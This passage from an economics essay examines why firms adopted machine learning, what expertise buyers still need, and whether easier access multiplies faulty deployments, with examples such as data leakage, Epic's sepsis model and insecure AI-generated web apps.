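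Some details support a causal reading. The allowance reduced the use of cloud storage and databases but had no significant effect on cloud email or office software, which are poor substitutes for a server. It didn't increase investment in land and buildings, which weren't eligible. Data analysts' wages at the affected firms also fell by about 1.6% compared with those elsewhere, while other workers' wages didn't change significantly.

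The comparison has a serious weakness because the firms with the incentive were, by definition, the ones that had previously invested less, and heavy investors may take up any new technology sooner. Researchers normally check for this by testing whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy began. DeStefano and colleagues could do that for investment but not for the cloud or AI, which were too new. They got similar results for the cloud after leaving out the largest investors and allowing for different trends by size and industry.

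The estimate for AI is also implausibly large for a tax rule, though its direction is more believable. About 3.4% of British firms used AI in 2019, and the incentive applied to about 46% of all British firms. If the policy caused the whole 2.7-point difference, it cut AI use among the affected firms from roughly 4.6% to 1.9%.

### Did better results raise demand?

Perhaps machine learning spread because models became accurate enough to be useful. On this view, cheap inputs explain little, since businesses had no reason to want a bad model at any price. Suppose each mistake in sorting returns costs the retailer $5, and a model makes 26 more mistakes per 100 photographs than the staff do. The extra mistakes cost $1.30 per photograph, while the model saves 24 cents of labour, so the retailer would lose money even if the model were free. With 3 extra mistakes per 100, the cost falls to 15 cents,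 and a free model saves a net 9 cents per photograph.

In the three-cost example, better results raise the project's value and leave its cost unchanged. If the value rises from 100 to 200, the project goes ahead at the original cost of 180, even without free software or the cloud.

Several findings fit this explanation. In the survey that Acemoglu and colleagues used, firms named a lack of applicability as one of the two main limits on adopting advanced technologies. Zeng and colleagues found that AI was more beneficial when outside research had made it ready for a field. In their example, drug discovery, early projects failed because biological data were scattered and the methods immature, and later ones succeeded after researchers outside the companies had made progress on both. Better ready-made models also explain the doubling of AI use among British businesses between 2025 and 2026 more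 easily than free frameworks or rented servers do, since those had been available for years.

But the other main limit that Acemoglu and colleagues report was high cost, as one would expect from the usual explanation. Cheap inputs also helped produce better results. Researchers improved image recognition by training on public pictures with affordable GPUs and sharing their code. If that progress attracted customers, cheap inputs raised demand as well as supply.

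Price and quality are hard to separate even in principle. When a supplier releases a better model at the same price, the price of the old standard usually falls, so an economist can describe the release as either a rise in quality or a fall in the price of a given quality.

### Did investment and imitation do the work?

A manager who can't judge whether AI will be profitable can still see competitors announcing AI projects. Copying them is safer for the manager than doing nothing, because a failure that everyone shares is easier to excuse than being the one who missed out. Investors also fund suppliers heavily, which lets the suppliers charge customers less than the service costs to provide. Adoption could therefore spread before anybody knew whether it was worthwhile.

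If this were true, we would expect evidence of benefits to be weak. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and almost nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity so far. Calvino and colleagues found that firms using AI tended to be more productive than other firms, but after they allowed for skills and other digital technology, the advantage remained significant in only two of ten countries. Hainsworth found that sales per employee were about 35% higher at firms using AI. However, productivity did not change significantly when the same firm started or stopped using big data, which Hainsworth used as a stand-in for AI.

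These results fit equally well with sensible firms making an investment that takes years to pay off. A firm may have to reorganise its work and train its staff before it sees any gain. Poor early returns therefore don't show that managers were copying each other.

Asking managers has not settled whether firms adopted AI to keep up with competitors. The firms in Acemoglu and colleagues' survey most often said they had adopted advanced technologies to improve the quality of a process, replace an outdated one or automate work. The survey did not list keeping up with competitors as an option, and few managers would probably have chosen it. Adoption is highest in industries where AI has obvious uses, such as information technology and professional services, but this pattern could also reflect imitation, since firms are most likely to copy others in their own industry.

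Investment adds to the usual explanation by helping to explain why inputs became cheap. Technology companies funded the leading frameworks, and cloud providers spent heavily on data centres. Cette and colleagues suggest that firms may complain little about the cost of AI because suppliers are selling it at a loss to win customers. If so, some inputs will stay cheap only while investors are willing to cover the losses.

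### Were management and skills the real constraint?

By about 2017 any firm with an internet connection could download TensorFlow and rent a GPU, yet few did. Management and skills differ greatly between firms, so they can explain why one firm uses these tools and its neighbour does not. Availability can't explain this, because both firms have the same access.

Several statistical studies support this explanation. In addition to the evidence from European industries with more training and organisational capital, *Embracing the Digital Transition* finds that managerial quality mattered for AI adoption in Italy. Calvino and colleagues report that a one percentage point increase in the share of employees with a degree is associated with a higher chance of using AI: 0.53 points higher in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal. Some firms may have hired graduates because they were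 already using AI, but Cette and colleagues reduce that problem by measuring skills and management before the period they study.

Good management is a much weaker explanation for the timing. Firms didn't suddenly become better managed in the 2010s, so management can't be why machine learning spread then and not in the 1990s. It may have determined which firms responded once something else had changed.

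Suppose the example includes a fourth cost, reorganising the work, which is 60 for a badly managed firm and 10 for a well-managed one. Before software, computing and data become cheap, the project would cost the firms 240 and 190 respectively, so neither goes ahead if it is worth 80. Afterwards, the totals fall to 90 and 40, and only the well-managed firm goes ahead. In a survey taken at that point, management would explain the whole difference between the two firms, although neither would have adopted machine learning without the cheaper inputs.

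### Evidence that separates the explanations

This is a general problem with surveys that compare firms or industries in the same years, because software, computing and public data became cheaper for almost everyone at about the same time. Like most economists who use several years of data, Cette and colleagues remove any change that affected all industries equally, so that they don't mistake a general trend for the effect of training or management. This also removes the effect of a worldwide fall in the price of computing. Such studies will therefore tend to favour skills over prices as an explanation, even if falling prices caused most of the spread.

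Events that changed one input at a time are more useful. TensorFlow's release made deep-learning software easier to use on a known date, when the best models were not suddenly improving. Many more people then began to list deep-learning skills. The British allowance changed the price of owning a server compared with renting one, without making AI better or more fashionable. These events are the best evidence that software and the cloud each had a separate effect. Data has no comparable event, since ImageNet's release mainly affected researchers.

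Neither event tests whether the inputs worked jointly. To test that, researchers would have to find out whether the release of TensorFlow did more for companies with a lot of data, or whether the tax break held back AI most at firms that already had useful records. Rock's finding that the gains in share value went mostly to companies already using AI suggests that TensorFlow did more for companies with data, but those companies also had specialists and managers.

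To separate the effect of price from that of quality, a supplier must change a model's price without changing the model, as OpenAI did when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. If firms that had never paid for AI signed up in the following weeks, the lower price would be the most likely reason. If the new business came mainly from firms leaving other suppliers, the cut would have done little to make AI accessible to new firms.

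## What expertise is still needed, and how many adopters lack it

A lower price can lead a firm to adopt machine learning even if nobody there can check the model's answers. According to the usual explanation of why machine learning spread, many adopters are in this position because they lack deep expertise. The tools of the past decade almost completely replaced some of the skills that make up "AI expertise", but others are as scarce as before.

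### Four kinds of expertise

Many data projects follow a procedure called CRISP-DM. It has six steps: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment (Tambe, 2025, *Workforce Reskilling for AI*). The clothing retailer needs four kinds of expertise to complete all six.

Building models covers preparing the photographs, choosing a network and training it. This is what most people mean by AI skills.

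Judging statistical validity means working out how far to trust a test result. Suppose a model agrees with experienced staff on 95 out of 100 returned garments. That score is weak evidence that the model works if 95% of returns can go back on sale, because a program that sent every garment back to the shelves would do just as well.

Knowing the business includes knowing what each kind of mistake costs. Say that reselling a faulty garment costs the retailer $30 and throwing away a good one costs $10. If *p* is the chance that a garment is faulty, putting it back on sale is the cheaper choice when

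30*p* < 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* < 25%

A model can estimate *p*, but the $30 and the $10 have to come from someone who knows the trade.

Running and monitoring a system means connecting it to the warehouse software and noticing when it gets worse, for example after someone changes the lighting. Noticing a decline takes some statistics too. If staff recheck 200 decisions a month and the model is normally wrong 5% of the time, they will find about 10 mistakes, give or take 3. If the error rate doubles, they will find about 20 and probably notice within a month. If it rises to 7%, they will find about 14, which could easily be chance.

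Deep expertise consists mainly of judging validity and monitoring, plus enough knowledge of model-building to trace a fault.

### What the tools replace and what they leave

Frameworks handle the calculus and the GPU code. Automated model selection software also tries many models and settings and keeps the one with the best score. Cloud AutoML, the Google product that the retailer could have tried in 2018, worked broadly like this. No-code tools let people build a model through forms and menus, or increasingly by describing it in ordinary language. Customers who use a prediction service don't have to build anything.

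| | Building models | Judging validity | Knowing the business | Running and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Replaces the hardest programming | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves most of it |
| Automated model selection | Replaces the choice of model | Calculates scores, but someone must interpret them | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| No-code tool | Replaces programming | Calculates scores, but someone must interpret them | Leaves it | Often runs the model, but leaves the checking |
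| Prediction service | Replaces all of it | Leaves the test on the firm's own cases | Leaves it | Runs the model, but leaves the checking |

Automated selection can even make it harder to judge validity. Suppose the software tries 100 models on the same 200 photographs, and every one of them would be right 90% of the time in the long run. Chance alone spreads their scores, with a standard deviation of

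√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 100 would typically score about 95%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The retailer would then expect 95% accuracy but get 90%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, and a well-designed tool tests the winner again on photographs it has kept back. But a tool can test a model only on the photographs it has, so if all 200 were taken in July, the score is a poor guide to how well the model will do on winter coats.

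Prediction services leave the retailer with a recurring job, because it has to repeat its checks each time the supplier replaces the model.

The tools therefore replace most of the skill needed to build a standard model but little of the other expertise required. If so, firms that buy AI should need fewer specialists than firms that build it.

### Buyers and developers in France

*Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) compares French firms that bought AI from an outside supplier (AI buyers) with those that built their own (AI developers). It uses an official survey that asked about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees whether they had used AI in 2018 and where it came from. Some firms both bought and built AI.

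| | Buyers | Developers | All AI users | Firms not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all firms | 9.9% | 3.2% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Employ ICT specialists | 23% | 59% | 30% | 16% |
| Train other staff in ICT | 25% | 40% | 28% | 18% |
| Average number of employees | 137 | 268 | 154 | 51 |

ICT stands for information and communication technology, so an ICT specialist may be a network technician who has never trained a model.

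The buyers in the table include firms that also develop AI, which hides how few specialists the others have. Subtracting developers from all users leaves the firms that only buy, 8.2% of the total. The share of them with ICT specialists is

(0.30 × 11.4 − 0.59 × 3.2) / 8.2 ≈ 19%

Firms that only buy AI are thus barely more likely to employ an ICT specialist than firms with no AI, 16% of which do.

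Part of the contrast between buyers and developers comes from size and industry, so Calvino and Fontanelli also compared similar firms. Firms with ICT specialists were 2.8 percentage points more likely to develop AI, a large difference given that only 3.2% of firms do so, but they were not significantly more or less likely to buy it. Firms that trained other staff were 1.9 points more likely to buy AI, though this was significant only at the 10% level, and such training had no clear link with developing it. A likely reason is that a buyer's staff need to know what to put into the system and how to interpret its output, but not how it works inside.

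Calvino and Fontanelli also compared productivity, measured as value added per worker in 2019. Firms that were already productive may be more likely to adopt AI, so they controlled for each firm's productivity in 2011, before the deep-learning boom, or in its first year if it was younger. They also controlled for skills, broadband and other digital technology. With these controls, firms that bought AI were about 2% more productive than similar firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Firms that developed AI were about 11% more productive, which was statistically significant. A second method, which models the decision to develop AI together with its effect, also found that developers were more productive, but the result was significant only at the 10% level.

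In these results, the evidence that developers gain is stronger than the evidence that buyers don't. The 95% range is about 0% to 23% for developers and −4% to 8% for buyers, so the two overlap.

Firms that both bought and developed AI were about 16% more productive than firms without it, again significant only at the 10% level. Firms that only bought AI were no more productive than firms without it, and firms that only developed it were not significantly more productive. Calvino and Fontanelli take this as a sign that the gain comes from using AI, since firms that only develop it are the most likely to be selling it to others. The results would also fit if people who can build a model get more out of the models their firm buys. But a firm that got better managers in 2015 might both do more with AI and become more productive, and that change would not be visible in its 2011 figures.

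### Do firms that build also buy?

If in-house experts help a firm choose and adapt the AI systems it buys, firms that buy AI should also be more likely to build it. Hoffreumon, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2023) tested this in *Make or Buy your Artificial Intelligence?*, using 3,143 European firms that answered a telephone survey in early 2020. They counted modifying commercial or open-source software as building, along with developing it from scratch. Of the firms using AI in the wider survey, 58.3% had bought some ready-made software.

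Their model gives each option a value to the firm:

value of doing both = value of buying + value of building + Γ

Buying and building AI are complements if Γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. In retail, Γ was about 1.0, so the odds of buying AI are about 2.7 times as high for a retailer that also builds it as for an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The estimate for scientific and technical firms was similar. In the IT industry, Γ was about −1.8, so the odds of buying are roughly a sixth as high for a firm that also builds. For the other ten sectors, the plausible range for Γ included zero.

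General enthusiasm for AI could also lead a firm to both build and buy it, so Hoffreumon and colleagues needed a factor that makes building easier without affecting buying. They chose distance to the nearest leading AI research institution, reasoning that nearby firms can hire its graduates. The estimated effect of distance was in the expected direction but too uncertain to rule out zero, so the result for retailers is suggestive at best.

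US federal agencies also use both routes. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) examined the government's list of 3,611 AI applications at these agencies. Of the applications with a recorded source, agencies had bought 37%, built 36% themselves and used both contractors and their own staff for 27%. They had built about half of the systems that make predictions from tables of data, but only 15% of those that interpret images or sound. Many small businesses could not make the same choice. Federal agencies are large, and they often have data that they are not allowed to send to a supplier.

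### Co-invention, the work that buyers still have to do

Even a firm that buys everything has to adapt it to its own business. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this work co-invention. They studied what happened when networks of small computers began to compete with mainframes, the large central machines that ran payrolls, cash machines and reservation systems.

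In the late 1980s, technologists expected the switch to be fast. The new systems were easier to use, and some people hoped that office staff, who already wrote their own spreadsheets, would also write their own applications using company data. Makers of no-code tools have similar hopes today.

Bresnahan and Greenstein followed more than 12,000 large American computing sites from 1989 to 1994 and found that the switch was slow. The costs of co-invention explained this better than supplier lock-in or obstruction by computer departments, two popular explanations that they rejected. Sites with complex or unusual applications had to redesign jobs and procedures as well as programs, and commercial software tools could not easily make that cheaper.

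A simple sum shows why. If a supplier spends *F* on developing a product and sells it to *N* firms, and each firm spends *c* on fitting it to its own work, the cost per firm is

*F*/*N* + *c*

Suppose a product for sorting returns costs $2 million to develop and 2,000 retailers buy it, so each pays $1,000 towards development. One of them also spends $15,000 of staff time defining the three piles it sorts returns into, checking a few hundred decisions and changing the warehouse routine. If the supplier finds ten times as many customers, each pays only $100 towards development, but this retailer's total falls only from $16,000 to $15,100 because it still needs the same staff time.

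A firm needs to supply less of the expertise itself when many firms do the same work in the same way, because a supplier can learn from its early customers and build those lessons into the product. Hoffreumon and colleagues note that finance and accounting were the first parts of the big business-software packages that companies adopted. Companies follow shared rules for bookkeeping, but each clothing shop decides for itself what it can resell.

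Generative AI also reduces the work of co-invention. In 2026 a coding agent can write much of the code that connects a model to the warehouse system, which would have taken a programmer weeks in 2018. Somebody still has to tell the agent that the shop accepts small marks on workwear but not on wedding dresses, and persuade the warehouse staff to use the result.

Castellacci gives the example of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. KPMG bought an assistant that its competitors can also buy from the software company SAP, and supplied it with 200,000 pages on software migrations its consultants had carried out. It did not train a model, and most of the work was deciding which of three million documents to include. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. The World Economic Forum collected this case for a report on successful projects, so it is an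 example of what co-invention can achieve, and its results may not be typical.

Castellacci uses "co-invention" only for applications that are new to the market, a narrower definition than Bresnahan and Greenstein's. By his definition, a retailer that copies a rival's sorting system is only adopting it, even though it has to do much of the same work. He also argues that the work required depends on the type of AI. Systems that interpret images need cameras and engineers to install them, while new uses of generative AI need little technical skill but a lot of reorganisation.

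### Domain experts or elite researchers?

If the tools leave business knowledge as the scarce skill, they should benefit the people who have it. Tambe argues this about "algorithmic bilinguals", his term for people such as nurses, accountants and marketers who can also work with machine learning. When different people hold the two kinds of knowledge, every change to a model has to go back and forth between departments, which causes delay. A marketer who can adjust the model without help avoids that delay.

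Rock's evidence begins with American job adverts from 2013 to 2016. By the end of that period, only a third of the adverts asking for skills in machine learning, data science and similar tools were for IT jobs. Employment records of large public companies show that these skills spread among domain experts between 2015 and 2021, and spread faster where software such as no-code tools had made them easier to use. In terms of his model, the tools lowered the ability threshold for people whose main job was something else. Investors also valued a company's AI spending more highly when its domain experts had such skills.

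As with TensorFlow's release, a higher share price reflects what investors expected, not what the company achieved. Tambe's data also can't distinguish deep expertise from basic familiarity. A marketer who lists machine learning as a skill may be able to run a no-code tool but not judge whether its score means anything.

*Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Tambe co-wrote, seems to point the other way. The study identified about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and junior researchers who later looked for work in the United States. Public companies that hired them got 8% to 13% more output from the same labour and capital, and the gain grew over time. These companies were in many industries, not just big technology.

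Baviskar and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. An earlier study of AI hiring in general, by Babina and colleagues, found no significant effect on productivity. Perhaps only the best researchers make a measurable difference, or perhaps they join companies that were already strong or improving.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different work. Elite graduates, who are strongly associated with AI patents, help a company do things with AI that nobody has done before, while domain experts help it apply existing methods. Most organisations can realistically rely only on domain experts, since 22,000 people could not staff the more than one million American firms that use AI.

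### Does a chatbot subscription need any of this?

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for large organisations, is about as ready to use as any AI a firm can buy. The firm doesn't have to train a model, and employees type requests in plain language. If complementary assets such as skills, software and good organisation matter even for this product, they probably matter for most AI that firms buy.

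In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared 417 American public companies that used ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 for which they found no account. The median user had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-user. Users had also invested more in research, software and organisation in the preceding years. The study measured investment in organisation by accumulated spending on selling, general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough proxy for things like management systems and training. Companies with about 2.7 times as much of this spending per employee were 2 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT Enterprise, a large difference in a sample where only 3% or 4% of companies did.

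Outside technology and other research-heavy industries, however, the association halved and was no longer statistically significant. It also has a simpler explanation than good organisation. Companies that spend a lot on sales and administration have many people writing emails and reports, which the product helps with, so they may have more need of a chatbot rather than more ability to use one.

Everyday use does not seem to require specialists. At the average organisation with job-title data, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of the product's weekly users, although many users' job titles were missing. Marketing staff sent more messages than the average user.

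Complementary assets may therefore affect which large companies buy such a service, but the evidence is weak and doesn't cover small companies, because all the companies in the financial comparison were public. Some of the "non-users" may also have had a competitor's product. Chatterji and colleagues all work for OpenAI or received payment from it, though a finding that adoption depends on a customer's earlier investments does little to promote its products.

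### Counting American firms without specialists

Nobody has counted the organisations that use AI without employing anyone who understands it. For the United States, a rough estimate is

employer firms × share using AI × share of those users without specialists

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with employees | 4 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Share using AI | 18% | 25% | 32% |
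| Share of users without specialists | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| Result | 0.3 million | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |

The number of firms is the most certain of the three factors. The low figure is the number of firms that McElheran and colleagues' survey answers represented, and the high figure is the Census Bureau's usual count of businesses with employees, rounded.

The low figure for the share of firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau's survey last winter, and the middle figure comes from its October 2026 results. The high figure is the October rate multiplied by 23/18, to include firms whose employees use AI even though the firm doesn't report it.

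The share of adopters without specialists is by far the least reliable figure in the estimate. The middle value comes from Calvino and Fontanelli's data, in which 70% of AI users had no ICT specialist. The low value is the share of French developers without one. The high value, about 93%, is the share of American AI-using firms with fewer than 50 employees. Using it assumes that none of these firms has a specialist and that every larger firm does.

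The French figure is from another country and is eight years old, from before firms could subscribe to a chatbot. It leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the majority in the United States and the least likely to employ a specialist. It also counts any ICT specialist, though few of them can judge a machine-learning model. All of this suggests that 70% is too low. But a firm with no specialist may rely on an outside business, as most AI users in Hainsworth's British data did, or its owner may be a programmer.

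A reasonable guess is therefore that about a million firms use machine learning without a specialist, and the true number is more likely to be higher than lower. But not all of these firms need one. The owner of a three-person business who has a chatbot draft an advert can judge the result by reading it. The retailer can't check every result from a model that sorts 100,000 returns a year, because the model saves money only if people stop looking at most of the garments.

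## Whether easier access leads to more faulty systems

If nobody looks at most of the garments a model sorts, the model can go wrong for months before anyone notices. People who worry about easier access fear that this will happen in many organisations at once. Their argument has four steps:

1. Cheaper entry brings in organisations with less expertise.
2. Less expertise leads to more faults per system.
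3. Suppliers' expertise does not make up for what their customers lack.
4. Faulty deployments therefore multiply.

A deployment is one organisation's use of a model for one task. It counts as faulty here if the model works so much worse than the organisation believes that the organisation, if it knew, would change the model or switch it off. By this definition, a clothing retailer's deployment isn't faulty if the model gets 10% of garments wrong but the retailer knows the figure and has planned for it.

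Easier access can increase the number of faulty deployments without increasing their share of the total. Suppose 1,000 firms with specialists each deploy one AI system and 2% of the systems are faulty, which makes 20. If 9,000 firms without specialists then each deploy one system, with the same fault rate, the number of faulty systems rises to 200 but their share stays at 2%.

| Chance of a fault among the newcomers | Faulty deployments in all | Share of all deployments |
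|---|---|---|
| 5%, because they know less | 470 | 4.7% |
| 2%, the same as for the specialists | 200 | 2% |
| 1%, because they buy from an expert supplier | 110 | 1.1% |

The number of faulty systems rises in every row because ten times as many firms are using AI. The share of systems that are faulty rises only if the newcomers' deployments are worse than existing ones, so it depends heavily on what suppliers can do for the newcomers.

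### Newcomers know less, but mostly attempt less

There is good evidence that cheap entry attracts firms with little expertise. This includes the rough estimate that a million American firms use machine learning without a specialist. In the UK government's 2026 survey, Ingham reports, 67% of businesses using AI and 78% of those planning to adopt it named limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases as a barrier.

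A year earlier, 54% of surveyed businesses already using AI felt ready to use it more, but only 34% of those planning to adopt it felt ready to start, according to *AI Adoption Research* by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Some of this gap will close as newcomers learn by using the tools.

However, most of these firms use AI for modest purposes. In the 2026 survey, businesses mainly used simple tools, particularly for generating text, and the most common purpose was administration. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. A clumsy paragraph in a letter is easy to see and fix, so a newcomer's typical fault probably does less harm than a fault in a bank's lending model.

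### Leakage, a fault that looks like success

Data leakage is the mistake that most clearly shows the link between expertise and faults. It occurs when the way somebody collected, selected or prepared the data gives the model an advantage that it won't have in real use. The model's test score is then too high, and the software gives no warning.

Suppose the retailer wants to predict, when a customer places an order, whether the customer will return it. An employee exports last year's orders and gives the whole table to an automated tool.

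| Order | Price | Sizes ordered | Return label printed | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 1 | No | No |
| B | $85 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| C | $60 | 2 | No | No |
| D | $30 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The tool quickly learns that customers who print a return label send the order back. Suppose customers returned 300 of the 1,000 orders in the test set, 270 by post with a label and 30 at a shop. A model that relies on the label gets the 270 posted returns and all 700 kept orders right, a score of 97%. But when a customer places a new order, nobody has printed a label yet, so the model predicts that every customer will keep the order. It is right 70% of the time and misses every return.

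Duplicates cause leakage too. If the warehouse photographs the front and back of each garment, and the software puts 80% of the photographs in the training set at random, then about 80% of the test photographs show a garment that the model has already seen from the other side. Say the model is right on 99% of those and on 85% of garments that are new to it. Its test score is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 85% ≈ 96%

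although it will be right only 85% of the time in use. To avoid this, an engineer has to put both photographs of a garment in the same set.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for leakage in their own field's work. Leakage had affected 294 published papers. They distinguish eight types in three groups: failing to keep training and test data apart, using inputs the model shouldn't have, and testing on cases unlike those the study is about. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Another, on tissue samples, had the same patients in both the training and the test set.

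Leakage can overturn a study's conclusion. Several papers in top political science journals reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined this research and found leakage in every paper that made the claim. Once they corrected it, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

The count of 294 papers is a minimum, since most reviewers read only the papers, not their code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a later post on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog AI Snake Oil, puts the count at about 650 and calls even that a vast underestimate. The share of papers affected is unknown because nobody knows how many papers in these fields used machine learning.

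Trained researchers made these mistakes, and other researchers had reviewed their work. An employee using an automated tool without any review is unlikely to do better. But the finding also complicates the argument, because it shows that general scientific training doesn't prevent the fault. In a 2022 *Nature* news article that Machine Learning Times reprinted in part, Kapoor said that machine learning is sold to researchers as something they can learn in a few hours and use by themselves, whereas nobody expects a chemist to learn to run a laboratory from an online course. Preventing leakage takes narrow expertise, including some knowledge of the business. Kapoor and Narayanan write that judging whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the field. For example, a warehouse worker at the retailer knows when the label gets printed, even without having heard of leakage.

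Businesses can also try a model on a small scale first, a check that many scientists lack. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this as one of the most common recommendations for catching leakage in engineering. If the retailer compares a month's predictions with what customers send back, it will see that the model predicted no returns. The comparison requires only time and a spreadsheet, but someone has to think of doing it.

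### Upkeep and data work

Some faults appear only after a model has been working well. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the difficulty of maintaining machine learning systems. The learning code is a small part of a real system, surrounded by much more code that collects, checks and passes on data. A change anywhere can alter the model's behaviour, which the paper sums up as "changing anything changes everything". If the retailer's courier starts recording delivery times in hours instead of days, a model that uses those times will treat a two-day delivery as a 48-day one.

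Sculley and colleagues also warned of feedback loops, in which a model influences the data that will later train it. Suppose the retailer's model sends some spotless dark coats to be cleaned, and the warehouse system records those decisions like any others. Next year's model will learn from those records that dark coats need cleaning.

Sambasivan and colleagues, also at Google, interviewed 53 people for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). The interviewees were building AI for uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States, and 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data caused trouble much later. Practitioners had often learned on clean, ready-made datasets and had little training in collecting their own.

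Both papers were written before general-purpose models were widely available. A firm that rents such a model has no training set to maintain, but it still has to send the model the right inputs and notice when they change. The papers also don't show that experts avoid these faults. Google had some of the world's best engineers, and they wrote about upkeep because it was a problem for them. Specialists add the ability to recognise the problem and budget for it.

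### When people who don't program build software

None of this evidence compares people with and without training. AI coding tools make the question easier to test, because they let people who can't read code produce working software. The faults in that software are in ordinary programs rather than trained models, but a retailer that uses a coding agent to connect a model to its warehouse could easily end up with the same faults.

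Lovable sells a tool that builds web applications from a description. In the spring of 2025, a researcher at its competitor Replit scanned 1,645 applications made with the tool and found that 170, or about 10%, let strangers read users' data, such as names, email addresses and financial details. These applications' databases lacked proper rules about who could see which records. A creator who tested such an application by logging in and clicking around would have found that everything worked.

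AI coding tools themselves wrote much of the unsafe code. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 language models, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. An experienced programmer would have received the same code from these models but would have been more likely to spot the flaw.

In early 2026 the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder said he had not written any of the site's code. Wiz found a database open to anyone, with about 1.5 million access keys for agents' accounts and 35,000 email addresses. The site's operator closed access to the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. The founder was an experienced technology entrepreneur, so the case is better evidence about unreviewed code than about beginners.

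These are good reasons to think that less expertise means more faults, but they do not measure how many more. Professional programmers also leave databases open, and neither Veracode nor the Lovable scan included a comparison group of hand-written software. Security companies profit from alarming findings. Coding models have also improved greatly since 2025, and a tool that automatically checks access rules could remove the most common mistake for both beginners and experts.

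### Can suppliers' expertise make up for it?

A firm that buys a system can leave avoiding leakage and writing secure code to the supplier's experts, who do this work for all its customers. When one customer complains about a fault, the experts can fix it for everyone. If this works well, the least expert customer gets nearly the same quality as the most expert one, and easier access could even reduce the share of faulty deployments.

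Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built into its software a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model. It is a good test of whether easier access leads to more faulty systems, because Epic had engineers and plenty of data, and the hospitals had extensive medical expertise.

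Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's own documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. Their results work out as follows for every 1,000 hospital stays:

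| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Model raised no alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

In one test, Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Results varied at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest score was therefore worse than chance, while the highest matched what Epic had claimed.

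Part of the trouble resembled leakage. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, a standard treatment for sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from the alert. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested how much this timing matters. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score during a patient's stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to close to 0.5 when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

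That study examined the first version of the model. Epic had already overhauled it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version. The results support both sides of the argument. One supplier had produced an improvement that hundreds of hospitals could use and probably would not have managed separately. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms.

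False alarms are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 50 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alerts are correct. Each hospital, rather than the supplier, has to decide whether its nurses can handle that many false alerts.

The study of the second version recommends that every hospital test the model on its own patients, and adds that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. Hospitals employ people who could run these tests, so having experts on staff does not seem to be enough to ensure that testing happens. A small firm with no experts is even more likely to rely on the supplier's figures.

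The sepsis model is an unfavourable case for suppliers because patients and record-keeping differ a lot between hospitals. A speech-to-text service, by contrast, does much the same job for every customer, and customers can see its mistakes. Suppliers' expertise therefore makes up for most of what a buyer lacks when the task is standard and errors are visible, but for much less when results depend on local conditions.

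*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Many of these organisations are probably large companies with good engineers. A small firm that does the same avoids the supplier's fee but also loses the supplier's testing.

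### Many separate faults or one shared fault

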